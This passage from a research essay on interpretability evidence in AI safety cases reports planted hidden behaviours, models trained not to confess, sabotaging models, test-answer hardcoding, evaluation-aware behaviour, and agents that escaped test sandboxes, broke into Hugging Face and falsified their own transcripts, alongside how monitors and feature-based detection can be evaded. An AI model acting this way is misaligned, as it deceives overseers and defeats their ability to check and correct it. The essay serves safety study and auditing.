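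An auditor can sometimes read a hidden motive from a model's activations without seeing the data that put it there. But the success rate is low, and the passages sometimes contain false details. The result also depended on the layer. Passages from just before the middle of the model mentioned reward-model bias, while those from two thirds of the way through mentioned only particular biases. An auditor who reads passages also cannot report a coverage figure, because there is no fixed list of possible passages.

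Among the agents that could search training data, those with access only to the first-stage data did better than those with access to all of it. Agents with all the data mostly searched the second-stage data, apparently because they expected the flaw to come from there. But the invented Oxford paper was in the first-stage data, and agents restricted to that data often found it almost immediately.

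### Fifty-six flawed models

AuditBench, which Sheshadri and colleagues released in 2026, allows much broader comparisons. It contains 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, each with one of 14 hidden behaviours. For example, one version favours Russia's interests when it discusses policy, and another gives only positive feedback to people who say they work at Anthropic.

The researchers planted each of 14 behaviours in two ways. They trained some models on 3,000 conversations that demonstrated the behaviour, mixed with 3,000 ordinary ones, and others on 40,000 documents that described it. Many of the models admitted what they did when asked, so the researchers added one of two kinds of training against confessing. The milder kind used only examples of answers that gave nothing away, while the stronger kind also penalised confessions. This produced 56 models, one for each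 combination of behaviour, planting method and training against confessing.

An agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5 then investigated each model and submitted ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. A run counted as a success if any of the ten was right. The researchers compared plain chat with 12 additional tools, one at a time, and ran the agent 16 times for each combination of model and tool, or about 11,600 runs in all. These were some of the results:

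| Tool added to plain chat | Success rate |
|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Continuing raw text, with a second AI model writing varied prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with the same help | 53.2% |
| Supplying the start of the model's answer, with the same help | 51.6% |
| Any of these three without the help | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Reading conversations from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
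| Steering the model's activations towards honesty | 22.3% |

The three best tools were black-box tools, which use only the model's input and output text. Five of the 12 were white-box tools, which use its activations. On models that had learned from documents and received the milder training against confessing, white-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models that had learned from conversations and received the same milder training, they made almost no difference. With the stronger training, they lowered the success rate by 3.5 to 3.8 percentage points.

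White-box tools sometimes made a large difference in a particular case. In one model that expressed scepticism about laws regulating AI, the agent found this behaviour in only 1 of 16 runs by chatting, but in 8 of 16 with a sparse autoencoder, which showed active features for AI governance and criticism of government. The agent succeeded even more often, in 15 runs, when it could instead supply the start of the model's answers with a second model's help.

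### Evidence that agents failed to use

While developing the tools, Sheshadri and colleagues judged each one by whether its output contained information about the hidden behaviour. They found that a tool could do well on that test and still not help the agent. They call this the tool-to-agent gap, and it is one of their main findings.

One model wrote code that hardcoded the expected answers to a set of tests instead of solving the problem. The sparse autoencoder correctly showed features for the input and output formats of programming competitions. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and coding, but never checked for hardcoded answers. Checking a hypothesis is fairly easy, but the agent first had to think of the right one.

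Other tools misled the agent. Steering models towards honesty often made them report faults they didn't have, and the agent wasted effort investigating these. The agent also neglected useful tools. In two thirds of the runs where plain text completion was available, the agent never used it.

An interpretability tool's own score is therefore poor evidence for a safety case. A reviewer who knows that a dictionary contains a feature for some danger still doesn't know whether an auditor would have noticed the feature and understood it. Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that a more capable agent might close some of this gap, but the detection rate would have to be measured again with that agent.

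The success rates are also generous because a developer with a real model doesn't know which of the ten guesses is right. Sixteen runs produce 160 guesses, and if only one run has found the flaw, someone has to pick the right guess out of all 160.

### Sound models among the flawed ones

Every model in AuditBench has a planted behaviour, so the collection can't be used to measure how often auditors would accuse a sound model. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) included sound models in a smaller test. They trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic, for example by deleting data or breaking code, and mixed them with two versions that had no such training. They did not train the saboteurs to avoid detection by auditors.

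Petri produced about 2,100 test conversations, and a human researcher had two hours to study the results. He classified all five models correctly, putting the chance of sabotage above 97% for each of the three saboteurs and below 50% for the other two. This is a good result, though tossing a coin for each model would also get all five right one time in 32.

The automated part of the audit flagged only one of the three saboteurs on its own. It found clear evidence against the other two, including statements that they intended sabotage, but that evidence was lost in the overall summary and the average scores. The researcher caught these two models by reading the conversations with the highest scores.

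One of the sound models, acting as a monitor, also gave a clearly false report. The researcher found no further examples of clear sabotage and didn't conclude that the model was a saboteur, but a stricter auditor might have. If one model in ten were flawed, and auditors caught 58% of flawed models and wrongly accused 20% of sound ones, about three quarters of their accusations would be false.

### Comparing a model with its earlier self

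None of the 12 tools in AuditBench compared a flawed model with the original Llama. An auditor who has both models can look for changes made by finetuning, which is further training of an existing model. Finetuning normally keeps the number and arrangement of neurons the same, so each neuron in the finetuned model has a counterpart in the original, and a computer can compare every pair. This check is exhaustive over neurons, but it examines only the differences between the two versions.

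In their second study of neurons, Shone and Dunlap applied this idea to models that researchers had finetuned to misbehave. Some had backdoors, hidden behaviours set off by a trigger. Others had become broadly misaligned after training on a narrow task, or had picked up a trait from another model's apparently unrelated output. The comparison helped locate the neurons behind the trained behaviour, and Shone and Dunlap used it to develop auditing methods that work from the weights. This helps with finding backdoors, because an auditor who examines weights doesn't have to guess the trigger.

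They also found that finetuning reuses functions that neurons already had. An auditor can therefore use descriptions of the base model's neurons to interpret a change. But the auditor shouldn't expect to find a new neuron devoted to the bad behaviour, because an old one could become active in a new situation instead.

The same comparison can test a developer's claim to have removed something from a model. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that others had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge rather than remove it, in some cases through mechanisms resembling backdoors. A developer who relied only on a model's poor answers to questions about cyberattacks could wrongly claim in a safety case that the knowledge was gone.

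Weights can also be compared without looking at neurons. *Watch the Weights* (2025) uses a standard piece of linear algebra, the singular value decomposition, to write the change in a weight matrix as a sum:

*W*new − *W*old = *σ*₁*u*₁*v*₁ᵀ + *σ*₂*u*₂*v*₂ᵀ + …

Each term responds to activations along one direction, *v*, and adds to the output along another, *u*. The terms are ordered from largest to smallest by the size of this effect, *σ*. In finetuned models, the largest terms corresponded to newly acquired behaviours. Monitoring activity along their directions stopped up to 100% of backdoor attacks with a false-alarm rate below 1.2%, though even a 1% rate would mean many false alarms for a popular assistant.

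The sum can be short enough for an auditor to check completely. The training that planted the AuditBench behaviours could change each weight matrix by at most 64 such terms, but this limit exists because the researchers chose a restricted form of training. A company that turns a base model into a commercial assistant may change its weights in thousands of directions, nearly all of them for good reasons.

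The comparison also needs a base model without the flaw. In the game with the hidden objective, the model learned about reward-model biases in the first stage of training and learned to exploit them in the second. An auditor who compared the finished model with the version from the end of the first stage would see a change in behaviour but not where the knowledge behind it came from, because both versions would have that knowledge. If the earlier version had already been acting on the biases, there might be no difference. Like the agents that searched only the second-stage data, the auditor would be assuming that the flaw arose late in training.

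### Planted flaws and natural ones

A developer who cites a detection rate in a safety case assumes that a real flaw would be about as hard to find as the planted ones, but it might be harder. Sheshadri and colleagues cite evidence that finetuning on a narrow task changes a small part of a model's internal representations in ways that people can interpret. A flaw that emerged gradually from many kinds of training data could leave a much fainter trace.

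Planted flaws can also be harder to find than natural ones. The AuditBench models were trained not to admit what they did, while a natural flaw may not be concealed at all. OpenAI's tests reportedly failed to catch GPT-4o's excessive flattery, although it was visible in ordinary conversations. In AuditBench, the agent reliably detected flattery by chatting with the model. Detection can depend more on whether auditors look for a behaviour than on how well the model hides it.

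One response is to plant each flaw in several ways and see how much the detection rate changes. In AuditBench, the average success rate across tools was 51.3% for models that had learned from documents and had the milder training against confessing, but 22.2% for models that had learned from conversations and had the stronger training. Nobody knows which kind of training best represents future flaws, so Sheshadri and colleagues recommend testing tools on many kinds. A cautious developer would use the lowest rate. If a tool detects 22.2% of flaws and raises no false alarms, a clean audit reduces the chance of a flaw from 10% to only about 8%.

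Defenders can also point to cases where an agent found behaviour that nobody had planted. Anthropic's red-teaming agent, for instance, found unusual behaviour in Claude 4 models, including a "spiritual bliss" state. This shows that an agent tested on planted flaws can find natural behaviours too, but it can't give a detection rate, because nobody knows how many the agent missed.

Auditors in these tests also have an advantage over real auditors. The AuditBench agent is told to find a planted behaviour, so it has a reason to keep looking when its first questions reveal nothing. Someone auditing a new commercial model may reasonably stop after a week of finding nothing. Mixing in models without flaws, as Treutlein and colleagues did, makes the test more realistic, particularly if the auditors don't know how many models have flaws.

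### Flaws of an unknown kind

The hardest problem is that researchers can plant only the kinds of flaw they have thought of. If auditors found all 14 AuditBench behaviours every time, and those 14 were a random sample of all possible kinds, the auditors could be 95% confident of missing at most about 19% of kinds. Testing all 56 models wouldn't improve that figure, because they contain the same 14 behaviours in four versions each. The figure also can't be relied on, because people chose the behaviours instead of sampling them at random.

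Researchers can partly address this by keeping some kinds of flaw out of tool development. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools using six of the behaviours and left the other eight for later tests. The detection rate for those eight is a better guide to how the tools would perform on a new kind of flaw. The test would be stronger still if one organisation planted the flaws and another audited the model without seeing the list. Even then, the result would cover only flaws that someone had imagined and managed to train into a model.

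A failed test doesn't have this limitation. On the hardest AuditBench models, the agent missed the flaw in more than three quarters of its runs, even though it knew there was one to find and had ten guesses. A developer who used the same agent and tools on a new model and found nothing would have little reason to claim that the agent would have found a serious flaw if the model had one.

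## How laboratories use interpretability evidence now

Developers already publish interpretability evidence about their models, even though auditors with similar tools miss many planted flaws. Most of this evidence appears in system cards, the reports that companies such as Anthropic release with new models. Anthropic has also sketched a safety case that would depend on such evidence.

### A safety case built on watching features

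Anthropic's *Three Sketches of ASL-4 Safety Case Components* (2024) contains hypothetical sketches for models that might be able to sabotage the organisation using them. ASL-4 is a level in Anthropic's policy for matching safeguards to a model's capabilities, and no Anthropic model had reached it at the time. The sketch that uses interpretability relies on the strong claim that the model will be unable to sabotage an organisation or undermine oversight without activating features that Anthropic monitors. If those features activated, an alarm would lead to a detailed analysis of the session.

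To support this claim, auditors would only need to find features that are necessary for sabotage, not list every feature. Researchers would look for them by studying models that commit sabotage in tests and switching off a suspected feature, a technique called ablation. If the sabotage stops, the feature was necessary for it in that model.

When the sketch came out, a critic questioned whether these experiments justified the word "unable". The critic argued that an unknown combination of features might produce the same behaviour, that researchers might have missed relevant features, or that the sabotage might come from a mechanism that features describe badly. The critic also expected the evidence to weaken as models improved, because a more capable model can find more ways to commit sabotage.

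For example, a model might delete its operators' backups using either a feature for secrecy or a feature for tidying up old files. If every test model uses the secrecy feature, switching it off stops the sabotage every time, and a monitor for it catches every case in testing. But the monitor would miss a released model that deletes the backups using the tidying feature.

The claim covers every possible act of sabotage, but the evidence for it comes from a sample of test models. If ablation worked in all 20 of them, it could still fail in up to 14% of similar models, at 95% confidence. There may also be no reason to think that real saboteurs would resemble the test models.

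Another participant in the discussion said that persuasive evidence would require finding one feature that was necessary for sabotage in every case, across a diverse and realistic set of test models. Researchers would also have to find it with very little searching through those cases, since a search through millions of dictionary entries will turn up some that fit by luck. The participant would then be more than about 80% confident that the feature would catch any particular attempt. If Anthropic shut the model down after a convincing detection, the risk would fall more than fivefold.

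That would be a valuable safeguard, but "reduces the risk fivefold" is a much weaker claim than "unable". The same participant thought researchers were unlikely to find such a feature and worried that it would raise too many false alarms. The test models might also coordinate to route their sabotage through one feature to mislead the researchers, although this seemed hard for models at that level.

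### Choosing which features to read

According to Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) in *Circuits Updates*, Anthropic's researchers typically start with transcripts in which a model does something concerning, then look for important features that were active at the time. They can use those features to monitor other transcripts or to trace what led to the behaviour.

Reading the features that were active in chosen transcripts is a sensible way to investigate a known problem. It gives no coverage figure for the dictionary, because the team has no reason to read the inactive features. A feature for a kind of misbehaviour that no tester has seen would probably stay unread.

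Even the chosen transcripts contain too many activations to read. A transcript of 1,000 tokens with 100 active dictionary entries per token has 100,000 activations. Many are irrelevant to safety, such as those for syntax. For the Claude Opus 4.6 system card, Anthropic narrowed the list with contrastive prompts, which differ in the property of interest and so help isolate the features connected with it. Der and colleagues still call the process unwieldy.

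Researchers have tried averaging the activations over a whole turn of conversation before applying a dictionary, which would leave 100 active entries in the example instead of 100,000. In one test, a model had wrongly answered 95 when asked for the highest number below 100 that doesn't contain a 9. The most active entries in an ordinary dictionary were about digits and arithmetic, but with averaging, the most active entry was for wrong answers to number puzzles.

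The averaged features were worse at identifying a particular turn among ten (74% correct, compared with 95%), but an AI judge preferred them 77% of the time as a complete description of a turn. Averaging gives an auditor a shorter list, but a brief sign of deception could easily disappear from it, because something the model represents on only one token in 1,000 contributes a thousandth of its strength to the average.

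### Testing a model that suspects a test

Anthropic has put much of this effort into evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that someone is testing it. The system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5 (2025) includes an attempt to measure its effect by steering the model's activations. A common way to find a direction for steering is to compare two sets of prompts:

*v* = average of *x* on test-like prompts − average of *x* on realistic prompts

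During a test, researchers replace the model's activations at some layer, *x*, with *x* − α*v*, where α sets the strength of the change. If *v* represents the model's suspicion that it is being tested, this should reduce that suspicion.

When Anthropic weakened such representations in Sonnet 4.5, the model misbehaved more often in some tests, so its ordinary results had made it look somewhat better behaved than it was. In a 2025 talk, *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind said that simple steering had worked better here than complex methods.

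If the model's behaviour did not change, the result would be harder to interpret. Evaluation awareness might have no effect on the behaviour, or *v* might capture only part of that awareness. For example, the model could recognise a test from an implausible company name and from a suspiciously convenient password, and represent the two clues differently, so removing one representation would leave the other.

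Later system cards use more tools. During Anthropic's audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the natural language autoencoders of Fraser-Taliente and colleagues revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. Researchers checked these findings with independent methods, including other interpretability techniques. Anthropic also looked for this unspoken awareness in Claude Mythos Preview and tested whether suppressing it changed the model's behaviour, as Yalvaçer describes in *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card*.

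In November 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2, which are the same underlying model with different safeguards, as Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains. The system card gives a number for evaluation awareness. An investigator with interpretability tools reviewed each transcript from an automated audit, and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10:

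- A score of 1 means that the readouts contain no sign of awareness.
- Scores of 2 to 5 mean that the evidence is weak, or that awareness is present but unconnected to anything the model did.
- Scores of 6 or more mean that the readouts connect awareness to a particular choice or action.

Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more on 43% of transcripts, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5. In *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, cheema (2026) criticises the card for leaving unclear how common awareness was and for including little about how it changed the model's behaviour. The 43% doesn't measure how often Mythos 5.2 was aware of the test, because the model may have been aware in some of the other 57% of transcripts without any visible effect.

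The direction of the effect matters as much as its frequency. A model that suspects a test might refuse a bribe it would otherwise accept, which would make it look safer than it is. If it thinks nothing in the test is real, it might also run a destructive command it would otherwise avoid, and so look more dangerous than it is. Both cases would count towards the 43%.

The figure also affects what the audit's other results can support. If auditors read 1,000 random transcripts and found no failures, the rule of three would give an upper bound of 0.3% on the failure rate. If they discarded 430 transcripts because awareness had influenced the model, the bound would rise to about 0.5%. This higher bound still assumes that the other 570 resemble real use. They may not, because the scenarios that seem realistic to the model may be the ones with less at stake.

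### Features that may only reflect the text

Internal evidence can also help reviewers interpret a bad action. *Section 4a*, in an online summary of the Mythos Preview card, reports that Anthropic's tools regularly found representations of rule violation, concealment and strategic manipulation during forbidden actions, even when the model's written reasoning gave no sign of them. Anthropic found no coherent misaligned goals in the model but considered the remaining risks non-negligible. Anthropic's card for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that interpretability analyses indicated it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressive.

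This counts against the most innocent explanation, that the model didn't know it was breaking a rule. But representing a rule violation is different from intending one, and another part of the Mythos Preview card shows how hard it can be to tell them apart.

In a section on model welfare, Anthropic describes asking Mythos Preview 450 questions about its own circumstances, such as how it felt about a conversation ending. Researchers measured representations of emotions inside the model and had an AI judge score the emotions in its written answers. The two measures agreed only loosely, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.46. At the highest correlation, one measure accounts for about 21% of the variation in the other.

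Some disagreements between the model's answers and its internal activity could look like concealment. In one answer, the model described something like resistance but denied that it was distress. The judge scored the distress expressed in the answer at 1.2 out of 10, while activity for concepts related to depression was two standard deviations above average. In other answers, dictionary features for fake smiles and hidden struggles were active around passages in which the model was writing about performing contentment. Anthropic concluded that these features did not obviously indicate "anything beyond a literal reflection of the text context".

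The same doubt applies to a feature for concealment that is active while an agent deletes a log file. Deleting a log is a typical way to hide something, so the feature might reflect the subject matter rather than the agent's purpose. Researchers could test this by rerunning the task with an instruction from an authorised administrator to delete the log. If the feature were just as active, its activity would be poor evidence of a hidden motive.

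The tool itself can also introduce errors into readouts. The Jacobian lens, which Anthropic uses to read concepts from a model's middle layers, relies on measurements of how small changes at one point in the model affect later points. The original version averages these measurements over many token positions. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, report that some positions are noisy enough to corrupt the average. Their improved version groups similar activations, fits a separate lens to each group, mostly discards the groups that give poor readouts, and filters out spurious words. It reveals the intermediate steps of a model's reasoning more reliably, but an auditor using the earlier version would have had to deal with the noise.

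In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its assessment of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low", citing increased uncertainty after disclosures about models' behaviour in cybersecurity evaluations. The misalignment rating for the 5.2 models is still "low". In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Mowshowitz (2026) tentatively agrees with that rating but complains that Anthropic gathers a lot of data and then makes its risk assessments largely by feel. A safety case would have to explain how the evidence leads to the rating.

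### OpenAI's guidelines for training runs

Safety cases usually support a decision to release something, but OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, applies them earlier, during training. OpenAI believes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for what it does. Ideally, this documentation would qualify as a safety case. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges that such arguments will be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because each new level of capability brings new complexity.

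OpenAI groups its initial guidelines under technical safeguards, operational guidelines and investigations of misalignment incidents. Interpretability has no heading of its own, but it fits under the first and third. A monitor that reads activations is a technical safeguard, and people investigating an incident will want to know what the model was representing when it acted.

OpenAI uses evidence from inside its models for monitoring. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) describes the company's layered system for monitoring its internal traffic. The first layer consists of activation probes, which are small classifiers that score a model's activations. The next layers are an AI reviewer, an investigative agent, an automated investigation and human responders.

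The value of a probe layer depends on how the system uses it. If probes caught 90% of bad sessions and passed only the sessions they flagged to a second check that also caught 90%, the system would catch 81%. If both examined every session, either could flag it, and their mistakes were unrelated, the system would catch 99%. A safety reviewer therefore can't judge from the probes' detection rate alone whether they limit what the system catches or add to it.

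Interpretability evidence is also harder to use during training, because the model keeps changing. A probe that works on one version may fail a few days later, after thousands of updates to the weights. Developers would need to renew the evidence throughout the run, and a safety case for the whole run would have to cover versions of the model that don't exist yet.

### An incident that investigators studied from the outside

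In July 2026, AI agents running a cybersecurity benchmark at OpenAI escaped from their isolated test environments and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The research organisations METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the incident. They relied on about 1,300 transcripts, the agents' written reasoning and a message board the agents had used (Henry, 2026, *Unread, Not Unreadable*).

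A weakness of this evidence was that the agents had researched ways to falsify their own transcripts because they believed a scorer would read them. METR found small falsified passages in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated and couldn't rule out that it had missed more convincing ones.

According to Henry, the words "activation", "interpretability" and "mechanistic" don't appear in METR's 91-page report or OpenAI's 51-page report. The incident shows that a serious investigation could go ahead without any evidence from the model's internals. This doesn't mean such evidence would have failed, since METR couldn't query the main model involved, and OpenAI told METR that its own researchers couldn't either.

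It also doesn't show that interpretability was the missing safeguard. OpenAI says that its current system for monitoring models' written reasoning would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in, but it wasn't running at the time. Henry supports such monitoring but wants developers to read activations as well, because the written reasoning of agents that are willing to edit a transcript may be unreliable.

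### Feature dictionaries and simple probes

The probes in OpenAI's first layer are a much older and simpler tool than a feature dictionary. The usual kind calculates one number:

score = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *c*

Each *x* is one of the model's activations. Researchers choose the weights *w* and the constant *c* by training the probe on labelled examples, such as harmful and harmless requests. A score above a threshold raises an alarm.

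In *Negative Results for Sparse Autoencoders On Downstream Tasks* (2025), Google DeepMind's interpretability team tested how well probes detect harmful intent in users' messages, including messages unlike those in the training data. Ordinary probes performed almost perfectly. Probes that could use only a few features from a sparse autoencoder's dictionary did worse, especially on unfamiliar messages. The team then made research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority.

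A dictionary can lose information that a probe would use. In the earlier colour example, a dictionary limited to one entry lost the green from a mixture of red and green. A probe on the original activations can still detect the green, but no probe can recover it from the reconstruction.

Individual neurons don't clearly outperform trained probes. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons using descriptions and readouts, without training a detector. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than searches for keywords or similar passages, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. They steered a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did.

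These results weaken the case for using dictionaries as monitors when labelled examples are available. They are less relevant to the search for unknown problems, because a probe can detect only what someone has given it examples of. Even a perfect probe for harmful requests provides no evidence about whether a model deliberately does poor safety research. An auditor might at least find clues to such behaviour in a dictionary, although the AuditBench agents often failed to follow clues of this kind.

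### From a full scan to particular problems

In April 2025, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a more ambitious aim in *The Urgency of Interpretability*. He hoped researchers would eventually be able to give a model a kind of brain scan that would be highly likely to reveal a wide range of problems, including tendencies to deceive people or seek power. Anthropic's goal was for interpretability to reliably detect most model problems by 2027.

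The scan Amodei describes would find most problems, so it would still miss some. If it found each problem 60% of the time, and a model had five unrelated problems, it would find all five only about 8% of the time. The scan would be a powerful test, but a clean result wouldn't support an exhaustive claim unless researchers also knew what the scan tended to miss.

Google DeepMind's team moved further away from ambitious reverse-engineering, the attempt to work out everything a network does. Nanda, Lewis Smith and six colleagues described the change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025). The team now chooses problems that stand in the way of a safe outcome from artificial general intelligence, favours those that suit its skills, and measures progress by experiment. Nanda and his colleagues wrote that most existing techniques struggle with the behaviours that matter today, which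 involve large models, complex environments, agents and long chains of reasoning.

Nanda explained in his talk that the team wants objective proxy tasks, meaning measurable tasks that stand in for a real safety goal. One example is reducing a model's evaluation awareness, because researchers can see whether its behaviour changes. An elegant account of a circuit can't be tested this way unless it helps someone do something. In a safety case, though, success on a proxy task supports only a claim about that task, and someone still has to argue that the list of tasks covers the dangers.

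Anthropic's interpretability team, whose members had first proposed listing all of a model's features, has also changed its priorities. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, says the team's main aim used to be fully understanding neural networks by breaking them into interpretable components and explaining how the components interact. Over the past year, the team has shifted towards research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, including detecting misalignment that models don't put into words and finding the causes of unwanted behaviour. It continues to do basic research on how models think and generalise.

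Lindsey's reasons are mostly about present needs. Models increasingly solve problems without writing down their reasoning, which makes them harder to monitor from the outside. Anthropic found Mythos 5.2 much better at solving problems this way than its earlier models, and OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Models have also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so developers have to investigate and publicly explain what happened. Such investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted.

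An investigator can find the cause of one failure without cataloguing the whole model. Finding it doesn't establish how many other failures are possible, so such investigations contribute more to fixing models than to certifying them.

### One imperfect layer among several

Nanda had already argued against relying on interpretability for certification. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* (2025), he rejected the idea that it is the only reliable way to detect deception in very capable systems. Interpretability tools make errors, and nobody can tell whether the tools have found everything that matters, so failing to find deception is weak evidence that there is none. He thought behavioural tests had serious weaknesses too, and recommended using interpretability as one of several layers of defence.

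A developer who wants credit for layering several methods has to show that they miss different flaws. If three methods each missed 30% of flaws independently, all three would miss only 2.7%. But if a tenth of flaws were invisible to every method, and each still missed 30% overall, all three would miss about 11%, or four times as many, even if their other misses were independent.

Interpretability may be useful here even when its detection rate is modest. A model that recognises a test can change what it writes, which affects every method that reads only its outputs. It may be harder for the model to change its activations in a way that also fools a probe. Developers would have to measure how much harder, and measure it again for more capable models and for training that rewards models for satisfying the monitor.

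### The case for continuing to seek full understanding

Layers that target known problems don't address the original worry about unknown ones. Someone who hopes to make a claim about everything a model might do still has a reason to pursue complete understanding, even if the work produces few useful monitors in the next year. ARC is pursuing this longer-term aim by trying to derive a model's behaviour from its weights.

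Cammarata thinks most neurons can be understood and argues that the prospects for understanding them have improved. Researchers can study a network's own neurons and circuits without first training a dictionary to extract features, and they can use large numbers of AI agents to test explanations.

If so, Google DeepMind's disappointing results with dictionaries may be weak evidence about what direct study could achieve. A dictionary is a second network that approximates the one being studied, and the approximation may have caused some of the problems. But Cammarata's argument doesn't address the practical complaint that understanding has to help with a real task, and Shone and Dunlap's neurons were still usually worse detectors than trained classifiers.

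At least one large developer is still interested in the more ambitious research. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI held talks with Goodfire about a possible acquisition or partnership, and that its chief executive, Sam Altman, was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

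## What kind of coverage a safety argument needs

A developer can report how many features its researchers have read, or what share of planted flaws its auditors found, but a reviewer can't determine from either figure how much coverage is enough. Aviation regulators have faced this question with flight software. They use coverage to check whether the tests were thorough, not as proof that the software is safe.

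### Coverage in aircraft software

Developers of airborne software follow a standard called DO-178C. *A Practical Tutorial on Modified Condition/Decision Coverage* (Hayhurst, Veerhusen and colleagues, 2001) explains the approach in the previous version, DO-178B. Engineers write tests from the software's requirements, run them, and then measure how much of the code the tests exercised, which is called structural coverage. How much coverage they need depends on how serious a failure would be, and level A is for the most serious failures.

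Consider a program that controls an aircraft's ground spoilers, panels that help it stop after landing. The program deploys them if the pilot has armed them (A) and either the wheels are spinning (B) or the landing gear is compressed (C):

deploy if A and (B or C)

A, B and C are conditions, and the whole expression is a decision. Engineers can measure coverage of this code in several ways:

| Criterion | What the tests must do | Levels that require it | Fewest tests here |
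|---|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | Run every statement | A, B and C | 1 |
| Decision coverage | Make every decision come out both true and false | A and B | 2 |
| Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) | Also show that each condition can change the outcome on its own | A | 4 |
| Multiple condition coverage | Try every combination of conditions | None | 8 |

These four tests achieve MC/DC:

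| Test | A: armed | B: wheels spinning | C: gear compressed | Deploy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| 2 | No | Yes | No | No |
| 3 | Yes | No | No | No |
| 4 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, so the change in outcome shows that A matters. Tests 1 and 3 do the same for B, and tests 3 and 4 for C.

MC/DC needs at least *n* + 1 tests for a decision with *n* conditions, while trying every combination takes 2ⁿ. Hayhurst and colleagues cite data from five airborne systems in which two expressions had between 36 and 76 conditions. At 100 tests per second, trying every combination of 36 conditions would take about 22 years, whereas MC/DC might need only 37 tests. *MC/DC Explained for DO-178C* notes that DO-178C still requires MC/DC at level A. NASA also requires it for its own safety-critical software.

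The shorter list of tests can miss faults. If a programmer had written "exactly one of B and C" instead of "B or C", all four tests would still pass, but the spoilers would stay shut when the wheels were spinning and the gear was compressed, as in an ordinary landing. An engineer who wrote tests from the requirements would almost certainly include an ordinary landing, while one who looked only at the code and wrote the four easiest tests would leave it out.

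Hayhurst and colleagues therefore insist that coverage is a measure, not a way of testing. The confusion persisted, and in 2022 EUROCAE, the European standards body for aviation equipment, published *FTP1042 Test Case Definition* to clarify a definition in DO-178C that "may seem to authorize structural testing", meaning tests that engineers write from the code.

Even good tests with full coverage don't show that the software is safe. If a safe landing required spinning wheels *and* compressed gear, but the requirement was written with "or", the program would pass every test of that requirement.

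Coverage does help with unintended functions, a problem that resembles a hidden objective in an AI model. Code that no requirements-based test runs may do something nobody asked for. When engineers find such code, they have to work out whether a test is missing, a requirement is missing, or the code shouldn't be there. According to official guidance that Hayhurst and colleagues quote, engineers can be more confident that the software has no unintended functions if the requirements-based tests pass and all the code is reachable and adequately tested.

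That reasoning depends on tracing each piece of code to a requirement, which nobody can do for the neurons of a language model. If no test activates a neuron, the auditor can't tell whether the tests have a gap or the neuron has a hidden function. Aviation engineers count code as exercised only if they have also compared its behaviour with its requirement. An auditor can't make that comparison even for a neuron that a test does activate, because there is no specification of what the neuron should do.

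### When one test can stand for many

Testers also save work by dividing inputs into equivalence classes. *Software Verification* (Rierson, 2017) quotes the DO-178C definition, under which testing one value in a class is equivalent to testing any other.

For example, a railway might charge nothing for children under 5, half price from 5 to 15, and full price from 16. A tester could try one age from each fare class, such as 3, 10 and 40. But if a programmer had used 99 as a code for "age unknown", the program might fail to sell a ticket to a passenger who is 99. The program treats 40 and 99 differently even though the specification puts them in the same class, so the test of 40 provides no evidence about 99.

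According to lecture notes from the University of Washington, discovering the true classes "requires perfect knowledge", so testers rely on rules of thumb. In *Partition testing does not inspire confidence*, Hamlet and Taylor (1990) concluded from theoretical models that the usual practice has little value for gaining confidence from tests that pass. Classes are more valuable when testers base them narrowly on failures they expect. A safety case mostly cites tests that passed, so it needs a separate reason to believe that each class is uniform.

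A language model can behave very differently on inputs that seem to belong in the same class, such as different wordings of one request. Angell and colleagues estimated that one rewording made a harmful answer about 300 million times more likely.

Evidence from inside a model could supply the missing reason. Gross and colleagues did this for a tiny network by proving that a small set of simpler lists could stand for all the others. To do the same for a chat assistant, an auditor might try to show that it represents a dangerous request identically in English and Hindi, and that nothing else about the message affects whether the assistant refuses. The auditor can test the first claim on examples, and Weng and colleagues found requests for which it was false. The second is an exhaustive claim about the model's mechanisms.

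### What happened when neuron coverage became a goal

*DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) extended structural coverage to neural networks. It counted a neuron as covered if the neuron's output passed a chosen threshold on at least one test input. Ordinary code coverage reveals little about a network, because the same few lines of code process every input. In each of 15 networks, with 132,057 neurons in total, ten random inputs ran all of the code but covered at most 34% of the neurons.

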